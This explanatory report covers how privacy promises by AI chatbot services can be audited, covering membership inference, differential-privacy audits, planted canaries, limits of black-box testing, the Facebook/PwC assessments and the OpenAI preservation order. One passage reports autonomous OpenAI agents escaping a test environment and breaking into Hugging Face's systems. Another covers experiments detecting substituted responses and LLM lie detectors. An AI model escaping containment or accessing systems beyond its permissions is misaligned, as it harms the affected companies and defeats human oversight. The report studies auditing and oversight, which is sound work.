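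Averages like these can hide how often a test's accusations are false. Suppose two tests each examine 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Test A flags 600 members and 400 non-members, so it is right 60% of the time. Test B flags 100 members and one non-member, so it is right about 55% of the time. Yet only one of the 101 records test B flags is a false accusation, compared with four in ten for test A. For claims about individual documents, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in calling for the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1%.

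### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two training runs that differ only in whether the data includes one person. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. An algorithm *M* is differentially private, with parameters epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), if for any two such datasets *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of possible outcomes

P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

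Apart from the small allowance δ, one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. That factor is 1 when ε is 0, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and almost 3,000 when ε is 8, so a smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee.

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is with an algorithm called DP-SGD. At each step, it takes a random batch of records and works out how each one would change the parameters. It shrinks any change above a set limit, which is called clipping, then sums the changes and adds random noise. Clipping limits any one record's influence, and the noise hides much of what remains. A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε based on the amount of noise, the number of steps and the sampling rate.

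The proof applies only to a program that follows the algorithm. If a programmer scales the noise wrongly, the true ε can be far higher than the company claims, even if the model otherwise works well. An audit can look for such errors by measuring how well a membership test performs.

### From error rates to a bound on epsilon

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general procedure. The auditor chooses a canary and runs the training algorithm many times, flipping a coin before each run to decide whether to include the canary. After each run, a membership test on the result returns "in" or "out".

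Let *S* be the set of models for which the test answers "in". When the canary was in the data, the probability of landing in *S* is the true positive rate. When it was not, the probability is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The limit applies to every possible test because the derivation does not depend on how the test works. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives a matching inequality from the "out" answers, using the true and false negative rates instead of the true and false positive rates, and then uses whichever of the two inequalities gives the higher bound.

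Suppose a company claims an ε of 1, with δ close to zero, and a test achieves a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1%. The TPR is 20 times the FPR, which gives a lower bound on ε of ln 20, or about 3.0. If the claim were true, no test with that FPR could have a TPR above about 2.7%. Ignoring sampling error, the result refutes the claim.

Someone looking only at the test's accuracy would have seen little sign of this. The test is right 59.5% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, an accuracy that even an ε of 0.4 would allow.

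The auditor has only estimates of the two rates, so the next step is to work out how far chance could have distorted them. Most audits use the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates limits directly from the binomial distribution (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*). The auditor takes a lower limit for the TPR and an upper limit for the FPR, each with 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The table shows the results for the same observed rates with different numbers of training runs.

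| Runs with the canary, and as many without | True positives | False positives | Low estimate of TPR | High estimate of FPR | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 12.7% | 5.4% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 17.6% | 1.8% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 19.2% | 1.2% | 2.8 |

With 100 runs of each kind, the auditor can't reject the claim that ε is 1, but with 1,000 the auditor can. The 95% confidence level means that the procedure should report too high a bound in at most one audit in 20, not that there is a 95% probability that this particular company broke its promise.

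Auditors can invalidate the calculation by trying many thresholds and reporting whichever gives the highest bound. Each extra threshold is another chance to get a high ratio by luck, and the standard method accounts for only one threshold. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated audits of a mechanism whose true leakage they knew. When they picked the best threshold afterwards without a correction, the bound exceeded the true value in up to 19% of audits instead of the permitted 5%, so a correct program could fail the audit. The error rate rose with more data, in one setting from 9% with 1,000 samples of each kind to 19% with 10,000.

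One remedy is to choose the threshold on part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated five published audits that lacked a correction, and the best valid bounds were between 5% and 93% lower. Some of that reduction occurs because the corrected methods are more cautious than necessary.

### Auditing with one training run

Training a large model hundreds of times just to audit it would cost too much. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to get the evidence from a single run by using many canaries at once:

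1. The auditor prepares a large number of canaries and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
2. The developer trains the model once, on the ordinary data and the included canaries.
3. The auditor scores every canary, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may abstain on the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses and calculates the lowest ε that could plausibly explain them.

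Because the coins are fair, the odds that any canary is in the data start at 1 to 1. If δ is zero, differential privacy means that the resulting model can be at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model can therefore raise the odds to at most e^ε to 1, so each guess is correct with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

For an ε of 1, this is about 73%. All the canaries share one model, so their scores may be related, but the coin flips are independent. Steinke and colleagues prove that this independence lets the auditor treat the guesses as if each had an independent 73% chance of being correct, the worst case the guarantee allows. If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6.

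Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier with a mathematical proof that ε was at most 4. With access to the intermediate steps of training, they showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Their calculation had the selection problem described above, because they chose the number of guesses that gave the highest bound. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the audit with a valid method, the bound fell by 34% for a claimed ε of 1 and by 13% for a claimed ε of 8.

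A gap like the one between 1.8 and 4 is hard to interpret because the proof may overstate the leakage or the audit may miss some of it. An auditor who picks the right datasets and does enough runs can approach the true ε. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) note in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that one-run audits of some algorithms give valid bounds but don't seem to approach the true ε.

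Later work has narrowed the gap. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, used a stronger membership test and raised the bounds by up to three times in some cases. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, used more of the information in each canary's score. Earlier methods reduce the score to a guess of "in" or "out", which discards how high it was. Agrawal and colleagues fit one bell curve to the included canaries' scores and another to the excluded canaries' scores, then calculate ε from how much the curves differ. For an image classifier with a true ε of 8, their bound was about 6.7. The method needs the noisy update from every training step, and its guarantee depends on the scores following bell curves, which they did closely in the experiments.

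### Why passing proves little

All these methods give a lower bound on ε. If the bound is higher than the ε the company claims, the claim is false, subject to the stated confidence. Otherwise, the claim may be true, or the test may be too weak to expose the leak.

To measure how much this matters, Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in a program that was supposed to guarantee an ε of 8. They compared their method with the original one-run audit and a later version by Mahloujifar and colleagues. An audit catches an error only if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

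| Planted error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many training steps, with no extra noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Records sampled twice as often as the proof assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |

The original method missed all three errors, including one that raised ε to 22. The version by Mahloujifar and colleagues caught two, and the newest caught all three. If an audit report contains only "no violation found", the program could therefore be sound or badly broken. The report would be more useful if it also included the bound that the same audit reached on programs with known faults.

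To confirm a privacy guarantee, an auditor has to check the proof and whether the program follows it. The auditor also has to consider the size of ε, because an ε of 8 would permit a test that catches almost 30% of members while wrongly flagging only one non-member in 10,000.

Differential privacy also covers only the model, not how long the company keeps chats or who reads them. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. They argue that the most pressing harms are outside these two topics.

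### The dispute over large language models

Early studies of membership inference on language models reported AUCs of around 0.8. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain that these results were unreliable because the studies took members from before a model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. A test could therefore tell the two groups apart by whether the texts discussed newer events. Das and colleagues used classifiers that had no access to the model and still outperformed the published tests on several of these benchmarks.

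In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested membership inference attacks on large language models and found that, in fair comparisons, the attacks often barely beat guessing. The attacks may have been poor, or training on a text may have left almost nothing to find, since developers train these models on enormous datasets and often use each text only once.

Hayes and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a much stronger test. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from the web. For each text, the test compared the target model's score with the scores of 128 reference models, some trained on the text and some not. The test clearly beat guessing, so training on a text has a detectable effect. But under typical training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. Repeating data made detection easier.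 When a small model made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

Hayes and colleagues showed that better tests exist, but an outsider can't train 128 copies of a commercial model. The weak early results therefore still apply to the tests that most outsiders could run.

Banaei and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in 2026. The Allen Institute for AI had released its model OLMo 2 1B along with the training data and the order in which the model processed it. Banaei and colleagues repeated one stage of the training, covering 50 billion tokens, with some documents swapped in. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched in source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random to insert. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without the insertions, was an almost perfect reference.

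Inserting a document that was new to the model once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The gains varied so much between documents that the main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a false positive rate of 1%, despite an AUC of 0.767. A refined score detected 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6%.

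The chance that a flag is correct depends on what share of the tested documents were in the training data. If half were, about 79% of the main test's flags are correct, but if 0.2% were, fewer than 1% are.

Some types of document were much easier to identify than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of research papers. The experiment included no chat messages, so it is unclear which of these a chat would resemble. Repetition helped in this experiment too. The test caught 6% of papers inserted once, and this rose to 14% with two copies, 41% with four and 79% with eight, although the last figures are based on only about 100 pairs each.

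Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger than evidence about a single document, because the random differences between documents partly cancel out. With the near-perfect reference, the test needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents were in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With an earlier version of the model as the reference, it needed 87 pairs. A publisher with thousands of articles is therefore better able to show that its data was used than a person with one conversation.

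However, the comparison documents have to be similar to the documents being tested. When Banaei and colleagues used StackExchange posts as the comparison for 13 papers the model had not been trained on, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

### Why a high score is not proof

Suppose a membership test flags the conversation about the blood test, and the user accuses the company of training on it. The company replies that its model would have given the conversation the same score even without training on it. To answer, the user needs to know how often the membership test would flag the conversation if the company had trained without it.

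Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the company can find this out. The user would have to retrain the model many times without the conversation, but she has neither the training data nor the money. Researchers have suggested several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find each of them wanting:

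- Texts written after the model's training cut-off are certain not to be members, but they differ from older texts in ways that affect their scores.
- Texts from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike. But the developer may have collected that source years earlier, so even the older texts may not be members. The stated cut-off may also be wrong.
- An author could compare a published text with unpublished drafts. But a finished text usually differs from its drafts, and publishing it changes what other people write.

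Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of publication by imagining that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every passage of the books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because Harry's name also appears in reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. Someone who compared the two versions to test the model would wrongly conclude that it had learned from the books themselves.

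The OLMo experiment measured a similar effect. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out of the training data still became more predictable, because the model had trained on other papers. This increase was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from including a particular paper. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how a company could challenge such a test in court. An auditor tells the judge that the test has identified a record in the company's training data, and the company then shows that the test also flags similar records that it never used.

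These objections apply to proving that a model was trained on ordinary text when the accuser can't retrain the model. They don't undermine audits of differential privacy, where the auditor controls which canaries go into the data. The coin flips in the OLMo experiment gave Banaei and colleagues the same advantage.

### Canaries with a known false positive rate

A data owner can gain this advantage by adding random text before the developer collects the data. For example, a news site could pick a nine-digit number at random and hide it in the code of an article's web page. Later, someone with access to the model's probabilities can rank that number by probability against the other numbers the site could have picked. If it ranks near the top, the model probably learned from the page.

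The false positive rate now follows from the random draw. If the developer didn't train on the canary, the model has no connection to which number the site picked. Whatever ranking the model produces, each of the *N* candidates was equally likely to be the chosen one. The chance that the chosen number is among the top *k* is therefore at most

*k* / *N*.

With 1,000 candidates, a canary that had no influence on the model has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. This bound holds however the model behaves, because the site picked the number independently of the model. The test doesn't require retraining the model or finding comparable non-members.

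The canary must be chosen truly at random, so a number that an employee makes up won't do. It must also have no influence on the rest of the training data. If people noticed the hidden number and discussed it online, the model could learn it from them, as with Harry Potter.

Several canaries can give very strong evidence. Suppose an auditor opens accounts at a chatbot company, turns training off, and types 20 independently chosen random strings into the conversations. When the company's next model appears, four of the 20 rank in the top 1% of their candidates. If the model had no connection to the strings, the chance of four or more ranking that high would be about 1 in 23,000. But the auditor has to report all 20 results. Someone who plants 100 canaries should expect one to reach the top 1% by luck, and presenting only that one would repeat the mistake of choosing the best threshold after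 seeing the results.

A poor ranking is much weaker evidence than a good one, because the model may have trained on the canary once and retained too little of it to detect. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted early in the training stage had lost about four-fifths of their measured effect by the end of the stage. Repeating each canary in several conversations would make it easier to detect. The auditor also needs the probability the model gives each candidate, which a chat window doesn't show.

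Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The owner of a text can watermark it by using a secret random key to favour certain words slightly, then test whether the model's output shows the same bias. Or the owner can get the model to reproduce a long, unusual passage from a short prompt, which would be extremely unlikely if the passage had not been in the training data. The New York Times used this second kind of evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Neither kind is available to a user who planted nothing in their conversation and can't get the model to repeat it.

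Strong differential privacy would make secret training harder to detect, because the noise that protects users' privacy would also help hide that their chats were used. If a company broke its promise not to train on chats, but trained with an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, a canary in a single record would have at most a 2.7% chance of reaching the top 1%, compared with 1% if the company had not used it. The auditor would need many canaries to tell the two cases apart.

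## How can a service pass an audit and still hide what it does with data?

If a company secretly trains on its users' chats, the training changes its model, so a planted canary may expose it. Testing the service's answers cannot reveal that a company has only copied the chats to a disk, because copying leaves the model unchanged. Auditors who work inside the company can find the copy, but they can also pass a company whose users' data has reached people who should not have it, as the accounting firm PwC did with Facebook.

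### Why answers alone cannot reveal a copy

Suppose two services run the same model with the same settings. Service A deletes each prompt after answering it. Service B does the same but also copies the prompt to a separate store, which never affects its answers. Given the same conversation so far, the two services are equally likely to give any particular reply.

An auditor with black-box access doesn't know which service she is testing. She sends a question, reads the reply, chooses her next question in the light of it, and continues for as long as she likes. Her first question can't depend on which service she has, so the first reply has the same probabilities for both. Her second question depends only on that first exchange, so it has the same probabilities too, and so does the reply to it. The same reasoning applies to every later exchange. Any complete record *t* of questions and replies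 is therefore equally likely with either service:

P(*t* | A) = P(*t* | B).

A test based on answers is a rule that flags some of these records and clears the rest. Adding up the probabilities of the flagged records gives the same total for both services, so

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B).

A test that flags 90% of services like B also flags 90% of services like A. In the earlier example where 20% of providers mishandled data, a provider that passed such a test would still have a 20% chance of being one of them. Asking more questions or choosing them more carefully doesn't change this.

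The argument holds only if the store affects neither the answers nor their timing. Service B can avoid a delay by making the copy after it replies. The memory tests of ChatGPT and other agents could detect stored facts only because the agents used those facts in their replies.

A test has little power to detect a store that rarely changes replies. Suppose the store has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing each reply. Over 100 questions, the chance that any reply differs is at most 1%, so no test can flag B more than one percentage point more often than A.

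White-box access to the model doesn't help either, because the model does the same calculations on each prompt in both services.

### What each kind of access adds

Each further kind of access lets the auditor check something that she would otherwise have to assume.

| What the auditor examines | Assumption this removes | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters and internal activity | That the answers come from the model the company describes | That nothing around the model copies prompts |
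| Source code and settings | That the code contains no instruction to copy prompts | That the machines run this code and no other |
| Logs, databases and internal network traffic | That the code did in practice what it appears to do | That the company has shown her every machine and store |
| Cloud bills and other outside records | That the company's list of machines and stores is complete | That nobody uses equipment missing from those records too |
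| Staff, in interviews that managers do not attend | That people follow the written procedures | That the staff know what happens and will say so |

An auditor reading the source code can catch Service B only by reading the code that copies prompts. That code could be outside the chatbot's own program, in the software that distributes requests among machines or in a tool that engineers use to trace faults. The auditor also has to assume that the machines run the code they read. Remote attestation, a hardware check explained in the next section, addresses that assumption.

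### Facebook and PwC

An auditor with plenty of access can still ask the wrong questions. Facebook settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2011, and the resulting 2012 order required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years, which PwC (PricewaterhouseCoopers) carried out. EPIC (2013), a US privacy group, published Facebook's cover letter to the first report, which describes fifteen weeks of work at the company's headquarters and more than 65 meetings.

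In 2014, an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook allowed this at the time, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), but the developer then broke Facebook's terms by selling the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. EPIC (2018) puts the number of people affected at 87 million. CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* reports that Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015.

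PwC's 2017 report covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, a period that included Facebook's discovery of the sale but not the original collection. 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook's privacy protections a pass* dates the report to 12 April 2017, some 16 months after the discovery. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" throughout the two years. The affair became a public scandal in 2018.

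Facebook passed partly because it had chosen what PwC measured. PwC ended its opinion, quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, with the qualification that it was based on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, both chose attestation, a type of assessment in which managers state that the company meets certain criteria and the assessor checks the statement. In a SOC 2 examination, a company designs only its own controls, but Facebook's managers also wrote the criteria. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

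An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, defines an audit as a check against predefined criteria. PwC's reports were not audits by that definition, although most of the press called them that.

Google's assessments show how weak such criteria can be. The seven criteria included having a written privacy programme, employees to work on it, and contracts with outside companies capable of protecting privacy. Google could have met all seven even if one of those companies was selling user data.

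The evidence could also be weak. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, an assessor needs only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, and written policies often count as evidence. Gray adds that an "inquiry test" could consist of rote questions to employees that repeat management's statements. Even 65 such meetings might not reveal that an outside developer had sold data.

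Gray also found no sign in the public versions that the assessors had mapped where users' data went, a step she describes as usually the key part of a privacy audit. A map of Facebook's data would have had to include outside apps. The public versions also don't appear to address problems the companies already knew about. Google's first assessment covered the period of an FTC case about its treatment of users of Apple's Safari browser, but the public version doesn't mention the case.

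Gray worked from heavily redacted reports, so the full versions may contain some of the missing parts. The redactions also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica.

PwC's opinion may even have been correct by its own criteria, since every control management listed may have worked. But it did not cover whether outsiders had obtained users' data, which users would have wanted to know.

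Two years later, PwC reached the opposite conclusion under the same order. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports on the assessment, which covered 2017 to February 2019. PwC wrote that it could not complete the work, but that if it had, it would have found the controls insufficiently effective. Facebook lacked an appropriate procedure for incidents such as third parties misusing data, and it had not properly authorised the developers who built products on its platform. Both faults are relevant to the Cambridge Analytica affair.

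So this type of assessment could produce a fail. But by then the FTC had reopened its investigation and Congress had questioned Facebook's chief executive, so PwC had little left to discover about where the problem lay. An audit gives users little protection if it finds a fault only after newspapers have reported it.

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's charge that it had violated an earlier order. According to Facebook's own account, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), the assessor under the new 20-year order has to "identify any gaps". The new assessor, Protiviti, reported "gaps and weaknesses", but MLex found that Facebook and the FTC had redacted the specifics.

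### Systems the auditor never examines

A company can also avoid scrutiny of a system by leaving it out of the audit's scope. Facebook regularly bought other companies, and Gray found no indication in the public reports of how PwC had dealt with them. According to a letter in the FTC's files, which EPIC (2018) obtained, PwC's examination included documents on the controls at companies that Facebook had absorbed, while companies that still ran independently took part in Facebook's privacy programme and "benefited from a number of controls" that PwC had tested. An independently run company could still have handled data in ways that nobody had tested.

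Gray gives two clearer examples. One of Google's assessments mentioned Motorola, a phone maker Google had bought, but excluded Motorola's compliance for more than a year after the purchase. In 2017 the FTC accused Upromise, a company whose browser toolbar collected users' data, of submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope".

Brundage and colleagues call this problem "portfolio blindness" when it occurs at AI companies. A developer may have internal research models, previews for partners, versions adapted to a single customer, and staff tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the flagship chatbot can be entirely accurate and still not cover a preview version that keeps customers' prompts.

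Even after a serious incident, a company can limit what investigators examine. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were restricted to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, so their findings, even if correct, could not settle any other question.

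### Changes after the audit

An audit that covers the right systems can still go out of date. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to a system that undermine an audit's findings. A company that keeps the same model can still change where a user's data goes by turning on a memory feature, connecting a new search engine or changing which prompts its filters flag.

A review of a service's data policy can quickly go out of date, as Anthropic's policy change in 2025 shows. Using documents from mid-2025, AL-Maamari found that Claude was the only one of five coding assistants that required users to opt in before it trained on their data. The study recommended such tools to organisations that put privacy first. But Mireshghallah and Li report that Anthropic then gave consumers until 28 September 2025 to opt out of training, and extended retention from 30 days to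 five years for those who did not. Business customers kept their existing protections.

Anthropic announced this change, so it was not hidden. But consumers who had chosen Claude because of the scorecard had to notice the announcement and act on it. An audit of the old settings would have gone out of date as quickly as the scorecard did.

A company could deceive its auditors by timing changes to its system around their visits. Suppose it copies prompts on 30 days of the year, and an auditor inspects the live system on four days. If she picks the days at random and arrives unannounced, she has about a 29% chance of visiting on at least one day when the company is copying prompts. If the company knows the dates in advance, it can avoid copying on those days. Change records would help her detect this, provided the company can't alter them.

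Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would use continuous automated monitoring for settings that change quickly and periodic reviews for matters that change more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions.

### Substituted evidence

A company could also treat auditors differently from ordinary users, or give them evidence that doesn't come from the system they asked about. Both are easier if the company can watch the tests, so Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments where it can't. For more thorough audits, they also want auditors to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the public uses.

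Goyal and colleagues measured how well an auditor could detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, instead of reporting its real response as an honest developer would. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, each of which took five numbers and answered yes or no. To make the deception hard to spot, they chose a substitute input that was similar to the auditor's but got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

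The auditor in this experiment was itself a small neural network. It learned from labelled examples of honest and substituted responses from about 1,050 of the classifiers, and the researchers then tested it on about 240 others. They varied three resources:

- access, from the yes-or-no answer alone to all of the classifier's internal layers;
- data, from 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier;
- compute, from 500 to 100,000 parameters in the auditor's network.

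They scored the auditor by AUROC, another name for the AUC described earlier. The table adds up the average gains they report for each step in access.

| What the auditor sees | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | about 0.50 |
| Also the raw score behind the answer | about 0.58 |
| Also the last internal layer | about 0.64 |
| Also the middle layer | about 0.64 |
| Also the first layer | about 0.69 |

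The auditor did no better than guessing when it saw only the yes-or-no answers, regardless of its data or compute. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers lose. The auditor could compare those details with the query it had sent. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but a larger network rarely made much difference.

A well-resourced auditor could do better than the averages, which include auditors that had learned from only one query per classifier. Those auditors did little better than guessing, even with full access.

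Detection also depended heavily on how carefully the developer cheated. In a cruder version, the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite answer, regardless of the classifier's confidence. The classifier tended to have low confidence on these inputs, so their raw scores were close to zero. An auditor who could see the raw scores caught the substitution almost every time.

The 0.50 result is weaker than the argument about Services A and B, which covers every possible test of the answers. Goyal and colleagues tested one design, which judged each response separately. An auditor who could choose each question based on earlier answers might notice contradictions. The researchers describe their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

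Other features of the experiment made the auditor's task easier than it would be in practice. A real auditor is unlikely to have many labelled examples of the deception she is looking for. In a separate experiment with four large language models, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies. With the most data and access, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types. A detector of substituted responses might fail in the same way when a company finds a new method of cheating. The dishonest developer in the first experiment also handed over real internal activity from the wrong input and did not try to forge it.

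Classifiers with five inputs are also very different from a commercial chatbot, so the exact scores should not guide decisions about how much access auditors need. Even a perfect detector would confirm only that the answers were genuine, as Service B's are.

### Promises that a court can override

A company may sincerely promise to delete data and then have to keep it, as OpenAI did during the New York Times lawsuit. US Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang issued the preservation order on 13 May 2025. She wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement (MLex, *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets*, 2025). The order covered paying customers' API outputs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days, and even temporary chats (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including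 deleted chats*, 2025).

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API requests under zero data retention. OpenAI had no stored prompts or responses to preserve from the zero-retention requests. A promise to delete data after 30 days protects users less against such an order, because the company holds the data for a month and a court can tell it to stop deleting.

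An auditor who tested deletion in April 2025 could have correctly reported that it worked. A customer who read that report in late May would have been misled and might not have known it, because OpenAI did not publish its explanation until 5 June, 23 days after the order. OpenAI wrote that it was storing the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The April audit could not have covered these new claims about data handling.

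On 9 October 2025, the judge approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new chats, with effect from 26 September, but OpenAI still could not delete everything it had saved. In an update on 22 October, OpenAI wrote that it would keep a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The period presumably begins before the order because chats that users had deleted in the previous 30 days were still on its systems. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI also had to keep data from accounts that the New York Times had flagged. A month after the general duty ended, the two sides were in dispute over 20 million randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations, according to *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025).

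The public knew about this order because it arose in a public lawsuit. Mireshghallah and Li warn that national security letters and law enforcement requests can also require companies to keep data, and that users may never learn of these demands. If the law forbids a company to reveal such a demand, an auditor who finds the data may be unable to report it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know which of these failures it could have caught. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

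| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to versions of one system, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
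| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
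| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and secret systems | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

When Brundage and colleagues published the scale in January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per audit. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, for $1 million or more. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, but suggested that they might become so in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon. Audits at these levels might cost several million dollars a year. For now, they propose making AAL-1 the minimum for developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 the near-term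 goal for the leading companies.

Auditors at the two lower levels are much better at finding carelessness than deceit. At AAL-1, they largely take the company's word. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves but assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They might well find stored prompts that engineers forgot to delete, but Service B could probably hide prompts it was determined to keep.

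The AAL scale also helps explain PwC's pass. The assessment relied on management's statements, which is typical of AAL-1, although its fifteen weeks of work and dozens of meetings look like AAL-2. A reader who judged the assessment by the hours spent would have overestimated what it could find.

The higher levels rely partly on compute accounting, in which auditors look for undisclosed training by tracking how a company uses its computing power. This would do little to expose Service B, because copying text takes almost no computing power. A billion prompts of 1,000 characters would fill about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Auditors would have to find that disk by using their authority to examine any system, or through a tip from someone who knew about it. AAL-4 includes rewards for whistleblowers, though Brundage and colleagues have in mind people who report theft or hidden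 computing power. Rewards for reporting hidden stores of user data could also help, since at least one engineer must have set up the copying.

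## Can secure hardware and cryptographic proofs close the gap?

Auditors may never find a hidden copy of a prompt, since making one need not change the service's answers. Another strategy is to build the service so that its operator never holds a readable prompt. The user's device encrypts the prompt, and only a sealed area of the operator's computer can decrypt it. The operator can still copy the encrypted text but can't read it without the key.

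Apple, Google and Meta already run services that process user data inside secure hardware. This makes it much harder to copy the data secretly, but users still depend on the hardware resisting attack and on someone having checked the code that runs inside it. Cryptographic proofs can show that a company ran a particular computation, but not that it did nothing else with the data.

### Checking a machine from a distance

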